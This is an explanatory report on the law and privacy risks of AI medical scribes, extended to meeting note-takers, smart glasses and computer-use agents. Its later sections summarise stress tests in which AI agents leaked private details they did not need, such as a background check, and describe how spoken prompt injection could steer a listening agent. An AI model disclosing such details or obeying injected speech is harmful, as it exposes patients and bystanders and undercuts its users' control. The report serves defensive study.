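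Saucedo also alleges that his chart wrongly recorded that he had consented, according to Paubox's *Sutter and MemorialCare face lawsuit over AI recording of patient visits*. If so, the false entry could have come from a template, a careless clinician or the scribe itself. Any of these would be a problem for other clinics too, because a chart note is often their only proof of spoken consent. Sharp told Medscape that patient safety and privacy remain top priorities (Medscape Medical News' *Sharp HealthCare Sued Over AI Scribe, Patient Consent*).

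The most detailed public complaint is *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), which the law firm Potter Handy filed in the Sutter case. Three patients are suing Sutter Health and MemorialCare, but not Abridge. Their five claims include violations of California's all-party recording law, the federal Wiretap Act and the state's medical confidentiality law, which lets each patient recover $1,000 for a negligent release of records even if the patient suffered no harm.

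The complaint gives less detail about what happened in the exam rooms. The patients say they received no "clear notice", so the hospitals could still produce a consent form or a line in the intake paperwork. The court may therefore have to decide whether such a line is enough. The patients also allege "upon information and belief" that people outside the hospitals may have had access to recordings for quality checks and "model improvement". Plaintiffs usually use "information and belief" for claims they suspect are true and hope to prove later.

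The hospitals can answer the confidentiality claim by arguing that Abridge processes medical information for them, since California lets providers share such information with companies that do this. The recording claim is harder to answer because the hospitals would need to show that the patients agreed to be recorded. The law firm Alston & Bird suggests that the suit may be a sign of growing legal risk for health systems, and that better consent procedures could reduce that risk.

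Pennsylvania also requires all-party consent. The class action there alleges that health care providers' use of AI violates the state's wiretapping law (O'Brien, 2026, *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office*). Highmark Health, which owns Allegheny Health Network, is also working with Abridge on software for insurance approvals. A court might find it harder to treat a scribe as a simple note-taker if the company providing it also passed information from the visit to an insurer, but there is no public evidence that this happened to the plaintiffs.

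Consent is also at issue in the Dayton case. Van Alstin reports that a parent of two children treated at the hospital, including for mental health, says nobody mentioned that the scribe was on. The suit alleges that the hospital didn't get proper consent from parents for Abridge to use the recordings, and in some cases didn't disclose that the recordings would help train AI. It seeks damages and a court order to stop the hospital from using the tool.

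The hospital says it uses secure, HIPAA-compliant technology. That may be true, but HIPAA compliance doesn't show that the parents knew. Ohio, though, is a one-party consent state, so a clinician there can usually record a visit without asking. The claim about product improvement will probably matter more than the recording itself. Van Alstin reports that the case has class-action status, but courts usually decide that much later, so it may still be only a proposed class.

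### Is the vendor a tool or a listener?

Much of the legal argument about AI that transcribes conversations is over whether the software is a participant's tool or a separate listener. A clinic can argue that its scribe is like a tape recorder, since the clinician is part of the conversation and uses the software to take notes. A patient can argue that it is more like a stranger who sits in the exam room, listens to everything and leaves with a copy.

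Whether the scribe company counts as a third party or only a tape recorder matters less in some states than in others. In a one-party state, the clinician can usually consent to a third party listening, so a patient who objects may lose either way. California's main rule on recording also applies to people taking part in the conversation, so Sharp would have needed Saucedo's agreement even if Abridge is only a tape recorder.

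The distinction matters when a patient has agreed to a recording without knowing that a company would receive it, or when patients sue the vendor itself. Another part of California's privacy act exempts participants in a conversation, and federal judges have used two tests to decide whether a vendor shares that exemption. In Graham v. Noom (2021), the judge treated a vendor that only processed data for its client as an extension of the client. In Javier v. Assurance IQ (2023), the judge asked whether the vendor could use the data for its own purposes, even if it hadn't done so.

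A scribe vendor would do much better under the first test, since its contract could count against it under the second. Abridge's standard business associate agreement lets it de-identify patient data and doesn't limit what it does with the result, which a patient's lawyer could cite as evidence that Abridge can use the data for its own purposes. A hospital that bans secondary use would have a much stronger argument that the vendor is only a tool.

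The closest federal ruling on AI and patients' conversations is *Lisota v. Heartland Dental, LLC et al* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. Megan Lisota had called a dental clinic supported by Heartland, which runs dentists' non-clinical services. Heartland's phone supplier, RingCentral, used AI to transcribe and summarise calls, analyse callers' tone and flag missed chances to book appointments. Lisota said she had never agreed to this.

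Judge Lindsay Jenkins accepted that Lisota could bring the case, because the harm she described resembled eavesdropping. But the Wiretap Act has an exception for communication providers acting in the ordinary course of business. RingCentral sold an AI phone service, so the judge reasoned that listening to and analysing calls was part of what its customers had bought.

Lisota also objected that RingCentral used the calls to refine its AI for other customers. The judge found this at least "incidental" to providing the service and distinguished it from scanning people's emails to sell advertising. That reasoning could help scribe vendors accused of training on recordings. The judge didn't decide whether Heartland and RingCentral were parties to the calls (Covington, *Use of AI call center without consent not a federal wiretap violation*, 2026). She dismissed the case again in July 2026 (Busch,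 in *U.S. judge dismisses lawsuit against DSO*).

This ruling offers hospitals only limited reassurance. The exception covers companies that provide phone or electronic communication services, and a scribe in an exam room doesn't transmit the conversation between doctor and patient. The ruling also concerned only the federal act, so it doesn't settle claims under California's or Pennsylvania's stricter laws.

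Courts have disagreed in related cases about tracking software on hospital websites. In July 2026 a federal judge let a state wiretap claim proceed against a Pennsylvania hospital accused of sending visitors' health information to Meta (Law360's *Pa. Hospital Must Face Bulk Of Website Pixel Tracking Row*). In October, Washington's Supreme Court ruled that the state's privacy act doesn't bar Seattle Children's Hospital from using Meta's tracking tool on its public website (Law360's *Wash. Justices Say Privacy Act Doesn't Bar Hospital Pixel Use*). A search on a public website is less private than a conversation with a doctor, so the Washington decision probably wouldn't protect a hospital that recorded visits secretly.

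### Can a patient get the recording?

In a different Washington case, Raphael v. Mantei, Gail Renee Raphael wanted the recording of her last appointment with her primary care doctor, a video visit in March 2026 (Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?*). A Clark County Superior Court judge ruled that she had no right to it.

Washington's medical records law gives patients access to their health information, except information that a provider compiles and uses only for administrative and similar purposes. According to the AMA, the judge put the audio in that category and compared it to a doctor's handwritten notes. The AMA calls this one of the first such rulings in the country.

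The comparison works if the audio is only a temporary aid to writing the note. A doctor who jots "knee, 3 wks" on a pad and types up the visit later doesn't have to keep the pad. But unlike the pad, which has only what the doctor chose to write, the recording has the patient's own words, including any that the note got wrong. The exception also becomes harder to defend if the hospital uses the audio for anything clinical, such as voice analysis to detect depression, because the recordings are then hard to call purely administrative.

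Other courts don't have to follow a county court's ruling. HIPAA separately gives patients a right to access their medical records and other records that a provider uses to make decisions about patients. A clinic could argue that it bases decisions on the signed note, not the audio. That argument would be weaker if the doctor replayed the recording before choosing a treatment. Epstein Becker Green says that transcripts, prompts and confidence scores accumulate in addition to the finished note, and that health systems must decide which of them belong in the legal medical record.

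### State laws on AI disclosure and therapy

Some states have added rules about AI to their older recording laws. They cover different things, so a scribe may fall under one and not another.

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, requires a disclaimer on messages to patients about clinical matters when generative AI wrote them. A message is exempt if a licensed professional has read and reviewed it. A signed note therefore needs no disclaimer, but a visit summary that the scribe sends to the patient without review does.

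The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires providers who use AI in relation to a health care service to tell the patient, generally no later than the day of the service. That wording seems broad enough to include a scribe. But Texas requires only one party's consent to record a conversation, so a patient there may have a right to know about the AI without a right to refuse the recording.

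Illinois has stricter rules for therapy. Its 2025 law on AI in psychological services bars AI from conducting therapy but lets licensed therapists use it for support work such as keeping records. Before a therapist records or transcribes a session for this purpose, the client must receive written notice that AI will be used and what it is for, and then give explicit consent. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent. Nevada also passed a law in 2025 that bars AI from therapy but allows it for administrative tasks.

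The Illinois rule would address some of the objections to therapy scribes, since a client couldn't agree by overlooking a line in a form. It's less clear whether "what the tool is for" includes the vendor's use of de-identified transcripts to improve its product, so a therapist in Illinois who uses SimplePractice's Note Taker would be wise to mention that use in the notice.

### Britain and the European Union

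Under NHS England's information governance guidance, a patient can ask for a copy of the scribe's audio and transcript as well as the note, and the organisation generally has a month to provide them. Once it receives the request, it must also stop any scheduled deletion of that patient's data. Raphael would therefore have had a much stronger claim in England.

In England, organisations may delete the recording once the clinician signs the note, so a patient who notices an error a month later may find that the recording is gone, even if they had a right to it. A patient who acts before the recording is deleted can challenge the accuracy of the data and ask the organisation to restrict its use, which also prevents deletion until the organisation has considered the challenge.

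A patient's refusal applies only to future use of the scribe, not to recordings already made. If a patient lacks the capacity to decide, staff should look for someone with legal authority to decide for them, or for earlier signs that the patient objected. If they find neither, they decide in the patient's best interests. According to the guidance, the duty to mention the scribe every time could become unnecessary for patients who already know the technology.

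UK data protection law calls an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data a "controller", and one that only follows the controller's instructions a "processor". NHS England wants the health organisation to be the controller and the vendor to be the processor. If the vendor makes a significant share of the decisions, it may become a joint controller, jointly responsible for complying with the law. Health organisations should also make sure that the vendor uses patient data only for the individual's care.

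This is clearer than the US position because the organisation has to settle the vendor's role in writing before it records anyone. It will also almost certainly need a data protection impact assessment, similar to the privacy assessments that Ontario asked vendors for. The paperwork is only useful if someone checks it, and Ontario approved five vendors that hadn't submitted the assessments.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to health data, which will ordinarily include the audio of a consultation, according to Misrai and colleagues. The voice itself gets separate protection as biometric data only if software processes it to identify a particular person, for example by matching it to a voiceprint. Telling the doctor's voice from the patient's within one visit doesn't count as identification. Misrai and colleagues expect that hospitals will often need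 explicit consent to use recordings for clinical audit.

The EU's AI Act adds duties that depend on what the software is for. A scribe that only drafts notes is unlikely to count as high-risk, but an audit tool that evaluates clinicians probably would. Under the Act as passed in 2024, the duties on such tools were to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

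Since February 2025, the EU has banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data such as the voice, except for medical or safety reasons. A tool that graded nurses' empathy from their tone on calls, like the one Kaiser nurses described, could well be illegal there.

### Canada and Australia

Canadian regulators first ask whether a clinic needs to record at all, which US recording laws don't address. Regulators in Ontario, British Columbia and Alberta say a scribe must be "necessary" and "reasonable", according to the law firm BLG (2026). Convenience alone isn't enough, and an organisation that records full visits must show that it needs to collect that much information.

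Ontario's health privacy law requires express, informed consent for a scribe, but unreasonable data collection is unlawful even if the patient agrees, as Aird & Berlis' *The rise of AI scribes* explains. Providers may collect only the minimum data reasonably necessary for their purpose, so they also have to consider whether they need to keep the recording and transcript.

It's unclear how a clinic would pass this test. Saving about 16 minutes per eight hours of patient time seems like a convenience. Reducing doctors' exhaustion and letting them look at the patient are better reasons, but a regulator could ask whether the clinic could get the same benefits by recording only part of the visit or having the clinician dictate a recap. A clinic could defend the recording more easily if it deleted the audio quickly and barred the vendor from using it.

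The privacy commissioners of British Columbia and Ontario both published guidelines in January 2026 (QOSHE's *AI scribes in health care raise risks for patients and privacy* (2026)). The guidelines leave many practical questions to clinics, and law firms have since published their own guides, including McCarthy Tétrault's *AI Scribes and Privacy Risks* (2026), which treats storage, de-identification and valid consent as the main concerns. British Columbia's regulator for several health professions also tells its members that its professional standards on records, privacy and consent are the same whether they write on paper or use a scribe (CHCPBC's *Using a digital scribe for documentation* (2026)).

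Australia has a national privacy law and recording laws that differ by state and territory. The Privacy Act classes health information as sensitive, and clinics generally need consent to collect it. Some states also make it an offence to record a private conversation without everyone's agreement. Ahpra, the national regulator of health practitioners, tells clinicians to get informed consent before they use a scribe and warns that recording without it may be a crime. As in the United States, using the same scribe and the same script can be lawful in one state and risky in another.

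### When does a scribe become a medical device?

Regulators class software as a medical device if it is intended for a purpose such as diagnosing or treating disease. Device rules, unlike privacy laws, can require the maker to show that a product is safe and works. Makers sell most scribes as documentation tools and have good reason to keep them in that category.

In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of software from the FDA's definition of a device, including software for administrative support. It also excluded some software that advises clinicians, if they can review the reasons for the advice and don't have to rely on it. A scribe that drafts notes or suggests billing codes usually falls outside the FDA's rules. The exclusion for advice doesn't cover software that analyses a signal from the body, so software that checks a patient's voice for signs of dementia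 or depression is much more likely to be a device.

Britain is stricter about ordinary scribes than the United States, where the same product can be treated as office software. Under NHS England's 2025 guidance on adopting scribes, products that use generative AI to summarise a visit should have at least Class I registration with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, the UK's device regulator. Products that only transcribe don't need it.

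Class I is the lowest-risk class, and manufacturers generally declare for themselves that they meet its requirements. Registration gives the regulator a company to hold responsible if something goes wrong, but it doesn't mean that anyone independent has measured how often the scribe gets drug names wrong. In the EU, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions generally falls into a higher class, which requires an outside body to assess it. A scribe that only records what people said normally wouldn't need that assessment.

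Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration has one of the clearest tests for whether a scribe is a medical device. Software that only transcribes or translates a consultation isn't a device, but if it analyses the conversation and proposes a diagnosis or treatment that the clinician didn't mention, it is, and the vendor must register it before selling it.

Goodman and Morgan describe a hypothetical patient whose burning back pain could have been shingles. If the doctor says it is probably a pulled muscle, a scribe that writes "probable muscle strain" is documenting the visit. If an update lets the scribe add "consider shingles", it becomes a device under the Australian test, even though the doctor may see only one extra line in the draft. The suggestion might help the patient, but a clinic that bought the scribe to take notes may not notice that the product's legal status has changed.

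Mistakes don't change a product's status in the same way, because the rules depend on what the maker intends the product to do. A scribe that records a nonexistent aspirin allergy doesn't become a diagnostic tool, although the error could do as much harm as a bad diagnosis. In the US, the clinician who signs the note therefore keeps nearly all the responsibility for catching the error.

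## What precedent does this set for AI agents with wider sensors?

An ambient scribe has a narrow job, but it needs a recording of everything said in the room to do it. An outside company processes the recording, which includes people who never agreed to be recorded, such as a relative who arrives late. Vendors then find new uses for the data, such as suggesting billing codes. Several assistants outside medicine follow the same pattern, mostly under weaker rules. In stress tests, AI agents have often passed on private information they came across while doing something else.

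### Meetings, glasses and screens

The table applies the pattern to four other assistants. An asterisk marks an allegation from a lawsuit.

| Assistant | Its job | What else it takes in | Who else handles it | Other uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient scribe | Draft a medical note | Relatives, small talk, voices | The vendor and its subprocessors | Billing codes, insurance approvals, product improvement |
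| Otter.ai | Transcribe and summarise a meeting | Everyone in the meeting | Otter.ai | Training its AI* |
| Granola | Take notes on a meeting | People who may not know it is running* | Granola | Improving its AI* |
| Meta's AI glasses | Answer the wearer, take photos and videos | People nearby, and talk not meant for the glasses* | Meta and its contractors | Training Meta's AI |
| Computer-use agent | Run an errand in the user's apps | Whatever else those apps contain | Usually the company that runs the AI model | Memories for later tasks, in some products |

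Otter.ai, the tool that recorded the Ontario doctors, faces a consolidated class action in California. The plaintiffs say it recorded meetings without everyone's consent and trained its AI on the recordings. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg expected the case to produce the first ruling on whether a transcription service is an eavesdropper or only a tool of the person who switches it on.

On 13 August 2026, Judge Eumi Lee let the main wiretapping and privacy claims against Otter.ai go ahead and dismissed the computer-hacking claims, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). Otter.ai had argued that it only provides a service to the account holder or host. The judge found it plausible, on the plaintiffs' account, that the company used the conversations for its own commercial purposes, as Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking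 Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) reports that the court held Otter.ai to be an eavesdropper, but that overstates a ruling made before anyone had proved anything. Even so, a scribe vendor that reuses de-identified transcripts could face the same argument.

Granola works without a visible bot, taking sound directly from the user's microphone and speakers, and the complaint against it alleges that the company advertises this as a feature. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) adds that Granola notifies other participants only if the customer turns that on. The plaintiff also alleges that on some plans Granola uses anonymised meetings to improve its models unless the customer opts out. The other participants have no account and so no setting to change, much like the clients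 of a therapist who uses SimplePractice.

Corporate lawyers have begun removing AI note-takers before meetings start, according to PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026). But they can only do this when the note-taker is visible to them.

Wearable devices can record people who aren't in a meeting. In February 2026, two Swedish newspapers reported that workers in Kenya employed by the contractor Sama had reviewed footage from Meta's glasses to help train its AI. One worker said, "We see everything, from living rooms to naked bodies" (Fortune, 2026). Fortune also reported that lawyers in a US suit over the glasses later amended their complaint to cover bystanders. Meta ended its contract with Sama, and 1,108 workers got six days' notice (The Next Web, *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses see*).

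In a second suit, a California man alleged in October 2026 that his glasses had recorded audio of several conversations although he hadn't said the trigger words, according to Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says*. Levine (2026) reports in *Meta AI Glasses Lawsuit* that the man had worn them for sensitive conversations, including some with doctors, and that Meta says it has resolved the problem. If his account is right, a patient's own glasses could record a visit at which the patient had refused the scribe.

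The clearest limit on a scribe is that a clinician starts and stops it. Recording pendants and similar devices lack this limit and can run all day. *Evaluating Memory Capability in Continuous Lifelog Scenario* (2026) notes that their logs inevitably include colleagues, relatives and strangers.

Computer-use agents are AI systems that operate a person's apps, often by looking at the screen and clicking, so they take in text and images instead of speech. An agent that has to find one email may be able to read the whole inbox. US courts may be slow to treat that access as an injury. In *Thele v. Google*, users objected that Google had switched on its Gemini assistant by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet. A judge dismissed the complaint in July 2026 because it described what Gemini could do with the users' data, not what it had done, according to the law blog Inside Class Actions. The plaintiffs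 have since amended it.

### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy as contextual integrity, proposed in 2004, holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting where someone shared it. *Loose Lips* (2026), a study of leaks between AI agents, gives the example of medical data that a person would expect to share with a doctor but not with a bank's loan officer. The data is the same in both cases, so its sensitivity alone can't explain why only sharing it with the loan officer is a violation.

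*Privacy Conductor* (2026) lists five features that describe an information flow. To apply the theory, you describe a flow by these features and ask whether all five fit the setting. The table does this for two invented remarks. In one, a patient tells her doctor, "My son is drinking again." In the other, a project manager tells her team, "I'll miss Thursday's deadline because I start chemotherapy that morning."

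| Feature | Exam room | Meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the information is about | The son | The project manager |
| Who sends it | The patient | The project manager |
| Who receives it | The doctor | Her team |
| Kind of information | A relative's health | Her own health |
| Terms on which it flows | In confidence, for the patient's care | To colleagues, so they can plan the work |

The doctor can use the first remark to understand why the patient isn't sleeping. A scribe adds the vendor as a recipient, which many patients would accept if the vendor only drafts the note and then deletes the recording. If the vendor passes the remark to an insurer, the insurer becomes another recipient. If the vendor keeps the remark in a pool of de-identified transcripts, the terms on which the patient shared it change, because the patient wasn't talking to help build a product.

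In the meeting, the manager chose to tell a whole team about her cancer, so a note-taker that treated all health information as secret would leave out the reason for the delay. But if the note-taker emails a summary that mentions the cancer to a client who was on the invitation, the news reaches someone she didn't tell. Sharing the information can also be wrong when the recipient already knows it. Suppose her boss asks the assistant six months later who should lead a large project, and it brings up the chemotherapy. The boss already knew, but the manager had shared it to explain one missed deadline.

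*Beyond Disclosure* (2026) applies the theory to assistants with long-term memory and concludes that a privacy assessment must continue after a company collects the data. This approach suits scribes better than asking whether the patient agreed to a recording, since most uses of the data come later.

Nissenbaum's theory is hard to apply to new technology because people haven't settled on norms for it. Researchers can survey people about what seems appropriate, but the answers may shift as people get used to being recorded. Another test in the theory is whether a new flow of information serves the purposes of its setting, and in medicine the main purpose is the patient's health. That would count in favour of using recordings to write a more accurate note and against using them to train an unrelated product, but people could still disagree about using them to train a better scribe.

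### Do agents keep information in its setting?

In *AgentCIScope* (2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues tested 12 combinations of AI model and agent software on 936 office tasks. The agents worked in apps such as Gmail, Slack and Google Docs, which the researchers filled with invented data. In one task, a recruiter asked the agent to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found a background check among the files and included details from it that the manager didn't need.

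None of the instructions asked for private information, and the agents could finish every task without revealing any. An AI judge counted a leak whenever at least one protected detail reached someone who shouldn't have it. The table shows seven of the 12 combinations.

| Model (agent software) | Tasks completed | Tasks with a leak, first run | Tasks with a leak in any of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
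| Claude Opus 5 (Claude Code) | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenClaw) | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 (OpenClaw) | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google ADK) | 95.4% | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Grok 4.6 (OpenAI Agents SDK) | 95.5% | 88.1% | 95.7% |
| Kimi K3 (OpenClaw) | 98.2% | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google ADK) | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

These rates are much higher than you should expect in everyday use, because Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked something and worded the instructions to encourage leaks, for example by asking for a briefing that someone could read without any other document. Comparing the agents is more useful. All of them completed more than 93% of the tasks, yet some leaked nearly three times as often as others, so a lot of the leaking wasn't needed to get the work done. The software around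 the model also made a difference, as the two rows for Claude Opus 5 show.

*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026), an earlier stress test of 15 agents, had a similar result across 117 scenarios in a set of personal apps. In one, the user asks the agent to send a colleague the office items from a shopping list that also contains personal items. On average, the agents leaked something in 67.9% of scenarios. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7% and included everything it was supposed to in 81.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro included everything in 96.6% but leaked in 98.3%. Three simple fixes each cut leaks by 33 to 36 percentage points among the agents that attempted the task and also improved their task performance, but many would still leak often.

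In the AgentCIScope tests, agents were most likely to leak information that doesn't look secret. They leaked personal preferences 84.7% of the time and booking details 76.5%, but credit card details only 17.1%. They also broke health privacy rules less often than general data protection rules. The models seem to have learned that certain kinds of data are sensitive, which is easier than working out who should receive a particular fact. If the models behind scribes behave the same way, they may protect a diagnosis but disclose the neighbour's divorce.

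*PersistBench* (2026) tested whether models with long-term memory bring stored facts into unrelated conversations, and found almost the reverse. Medical facts leaked into professional settings more than any other kind. The results may conflict because the two tests measure different things. An agent might not email your diagnosis to a stranger, but might still mention it when you ask for help with a job application. The tests also used different models, so neither result settles how well AI handles health data.

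Long-term memory makes this harder to control because users often don't know what an assistant has stored. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, cites an audit of 2,050 memories from real assistants in which the system had created 96% without the user asking. Most users wrongly assume that what they tell a chatbot stays in that chat, according to *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026).

*CI-Work* (2026), which simulated information moving around companies, found that agents leaked significantly more when reporting to superiors than when writing to subordinates. This is a concern for any hospital that wants an assistant to summarise clinicians' conversations for managers.

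### Tests with sound

Those experiments used text. An assistant in a room also has to work out who is speaking and whether that person is talking to it.

*Protecting Bystander Privacy via Selective Hearing in Audio LLMs* (Zhan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could ignore people in the background. The researchers used 200 recordings. In half of them, paid volunteers acted out conversations in settings such as a waiting room or a coffee shop. The researchers told each model to listen only to the main speaker, then asked multiple-choice questions about both people. The right answer to a question about the bystander was "I don't know".

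Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave that answer 59.2% of the time, and an audio version of GPT-4o did so 44.5% of the time. Zhan and colleagues then trained two smaller models on examples of the task, and these reached 96.1% and 93.8% while still answering more than nine in ten questions about the main speaker. So developers can largely fix this problem by training for it. But a model that declines to answer questions about a bystander has still received the bystander's words, and whoever stores the audio can play it back.

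*VoxPrivacy* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants that several people share, such as a smart speaker at home. One person tells the assistant a secret, and later the same person or someone else asks about it. The test has three versions. In the easiest, the person tells the assistant not to tell anyone. In the second, the person says "Let's keep this between us", so the assistant should answer only that voice. In the hardest, the person gives no instruction, and the assistant has to recognise that a worry about medical results is private.

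Gemini 2.5 Pro did the right thing in 81%, 76% and 66% of the English tests. Most of the open models were right about half the time on the two harder versions, which is no better than guessing. A text model scored 85% on the hardest version when the researchers told it who was speaking. Wang and colleagues conclude that the main barrier is common-sense reasoning, not voice processing. The comparison alone isn't enough to show this, because the text model didn't have to tell voices apart. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

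Neither experiment tested a medical scribe. *PrivAct* (2026) describes what may be the closest design for doing so, a test called ConfAIde. A group discusses someone's private affairs before that person joins the meeting, and the model must then write a summary for the latecomer. A hospital could adapt it by having a simulated teenager discuss contraception while her mother is out of the room, then asking the scribe for a visit summary addressed to the mother.

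### When a listening system can also act

A stray remark can do limited harm when a scribe only drafts notes, because a clinician is supposed to read the draft before anyone relies on it. Epic's scribe already suggests orders, though the clinician has to accept them. If a later product could send prescriptions, book appointments and message patients by itself, anyone whose voice reached the microphone could affect what it did.

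AI models don't reliably separate the instructions they should follow from the material they should only process, a weakness that prompt injection attacks exploit. A company can at least check where a document came from. Speech in a room has no record of its source, so the system has to work out who is speaking, and scribes sometimes get this wrong. If the system can also take actions, that mistake could lead it to follow a visitor's words as if the doctor had said them.

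Most such mistakes could happen without an attacker. A husband might tell his wife "just cancel Thursday," meaning a dinner. A doctor might propose a higher dose and drop the idea seconds later. The scribes that recorded the retracted thumb splint in the August 2026 census might have ordered it if they'd had permission to order supplies.

Recognising the doctor's voice wouldn't be enough protection. When Wang and colleagues had a similar-sounding voice ask for a secret, accuracy fell by about 5 percentage points for one Google model and 6 for a model they had specially trained. They tested requests for secrets, not commands, but both depend on telling voices apart. Zhan and colleagues also cite SACRED-Bench, a test in which researchers place harmful instructions within or beside ordinary speech.

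Enforcing limits outside the model is more reliable. *Privacy Conductor* points to recent defences that restrict what an agent may do with data it has read, so a mistaken or manipulated model can't exceed those limits. In a clinic, the system could fill in a draft from speech, but only a logged-in clinician could send it. That takes extra clicks, so a hospital might require confirmation for a prescription but not for a reminder that staff can easily delete.

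Hospitals should be most careful with a system that can hear private information, hear untrusted people, and send messages outside the hospital. Removing any one of those abilities would reduce the risk considerably. The ability to send messages is usually the easiest to remove, since a scribe can't do its job without listening.

### Is medicine the best case?

Medicine has protections that most settings lack. Doctors have a duty of confidentiality and can lose their licences, US hospitals need a privacy contract with the vendor, and a visit has a beginning and an end. Yet some therapists couldn't tell patients who would have access to recordings, and Ontario approved 11 vendors that hadn't supplied independent evidence of security. If these mistakes happen in medicine, a sales team using an AI note-taker or a stranger wearing recording glasses will probably do worse.

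Some of the trouble with scribes is specific to medicine. HIPAA lets companies reuse de-identified data without asking the patient, the fear of malpractice suits encourages hospitals to delete evidence, and US billing rules reward longer notes. Patients also depend on the person who asks to record them, whereas colleagues in a meeting are often closer to equals and can refuse, as lawyers do when they remove note-takers. But recording rules apply outside medicine too, and the ruling on Otter.ai came before any ruling on a scribe.

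The pessimistic argument is stronger on data reuse, because companies outside medicine have the same motive. ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026) points out that the easiest data for improving an AI product is whatever already flows through it. Medicine is a poorer guide to how much harm to expect, since a meeting summary rarely determines anyone's treatment.

The most important difference is what the person recording owes to the people recorded. A doctor who uses a scribe benefits from it, but also has a professional duty to the patient. Someone wearing smart glasses on a train has no such duty to the other passengers, who have nobody to complain to.

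### Which safeguards could carry over?

**Processing on the device** removes the outside company, so there is no vendor to hack, no contractor to watch the footage and no pool of transcripts to reuse. *Overhearing LLM Agents* (2025), a survey of agents that listen to conversations, recommends giving users this option, though it means relying on smaller models. As a compromise, a scribe could transcribe on the clinic's device and send out only text, which would keep patients' voices in the building. On-device processing protects bystanders less, because the wearer of a pendant still has a recording of them.

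A scribe can delete its audio once the clinician has checked and signed the note, and a note-taker could do so once the host approves the summary. A pendant that runs all day has no such moment, so its maker would have to set a time limit. Any memories the assistant has stored from the audio need the same limit. People may remain uneasy even if the audio is deleted. *WSCoach* (2025) describes a wearable that discarded audio immediately after processing it, but some users still felt that it was a form of surveillance.

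With permission for each purpose, the user allows the system to use a fact for one task, and the system has to ask before using it for another. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) describes a form-filling assistant that works this way. A separate model examines each field, passes on only the approved ones and can refer doubtful cases to the user. This approach follows contextual integrity most closely, and it would address many of the leaks in the agent experiments. Constant questions could annoy people, so it would work best with firm defaults, such as never sending anything from a medical visit to an employer.

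Camera glasses look ordinary and the wearer can start recording with a small gesture, so people nearby may assume the glasses are always on, according to *Mind the Gap* (2026). A recording light would help, but only if the wearer can't disable it. Granola's notices are much weaker because the customer chooses whether to show them. A signal alone also doesn't let anyone refuse to be recorded. In the complaint against Otter.ai, the plaintiff says rival services let any participant stop the recording, according to eWeek's *Otter.ai Accused of Recording Meeting Participants Without Their Knowledge*. Letting anyone present stop the recording would be a good rule for exam rooms too.

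Recording less is better than announcing that a device is recording. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) describes MeMic, a device that records only while its wearer is speaking. It did better than continuous recording on some measures of privacy and social fear, though it still picks up people who talk over the wearer.

**Fresh consent for new uses.** Companies can add a function to software that people already use, as Google allegedly did when it turned on Gemini by default. A new use should therefore start switched off, and the company should explain it before anyone turns it on. The dismissal in *Thele* makes this more important, because people may be unable to sue until they can show what the software did with their data. Fresh consent is also the hardest safeguard to extend to bystanders. A clinic can ask a patient again at the next appointment, but the maker of a pendant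 has no way to find a stranger whose voice the pendant recorded in a café. The maker should rule out new uses of those recordings.
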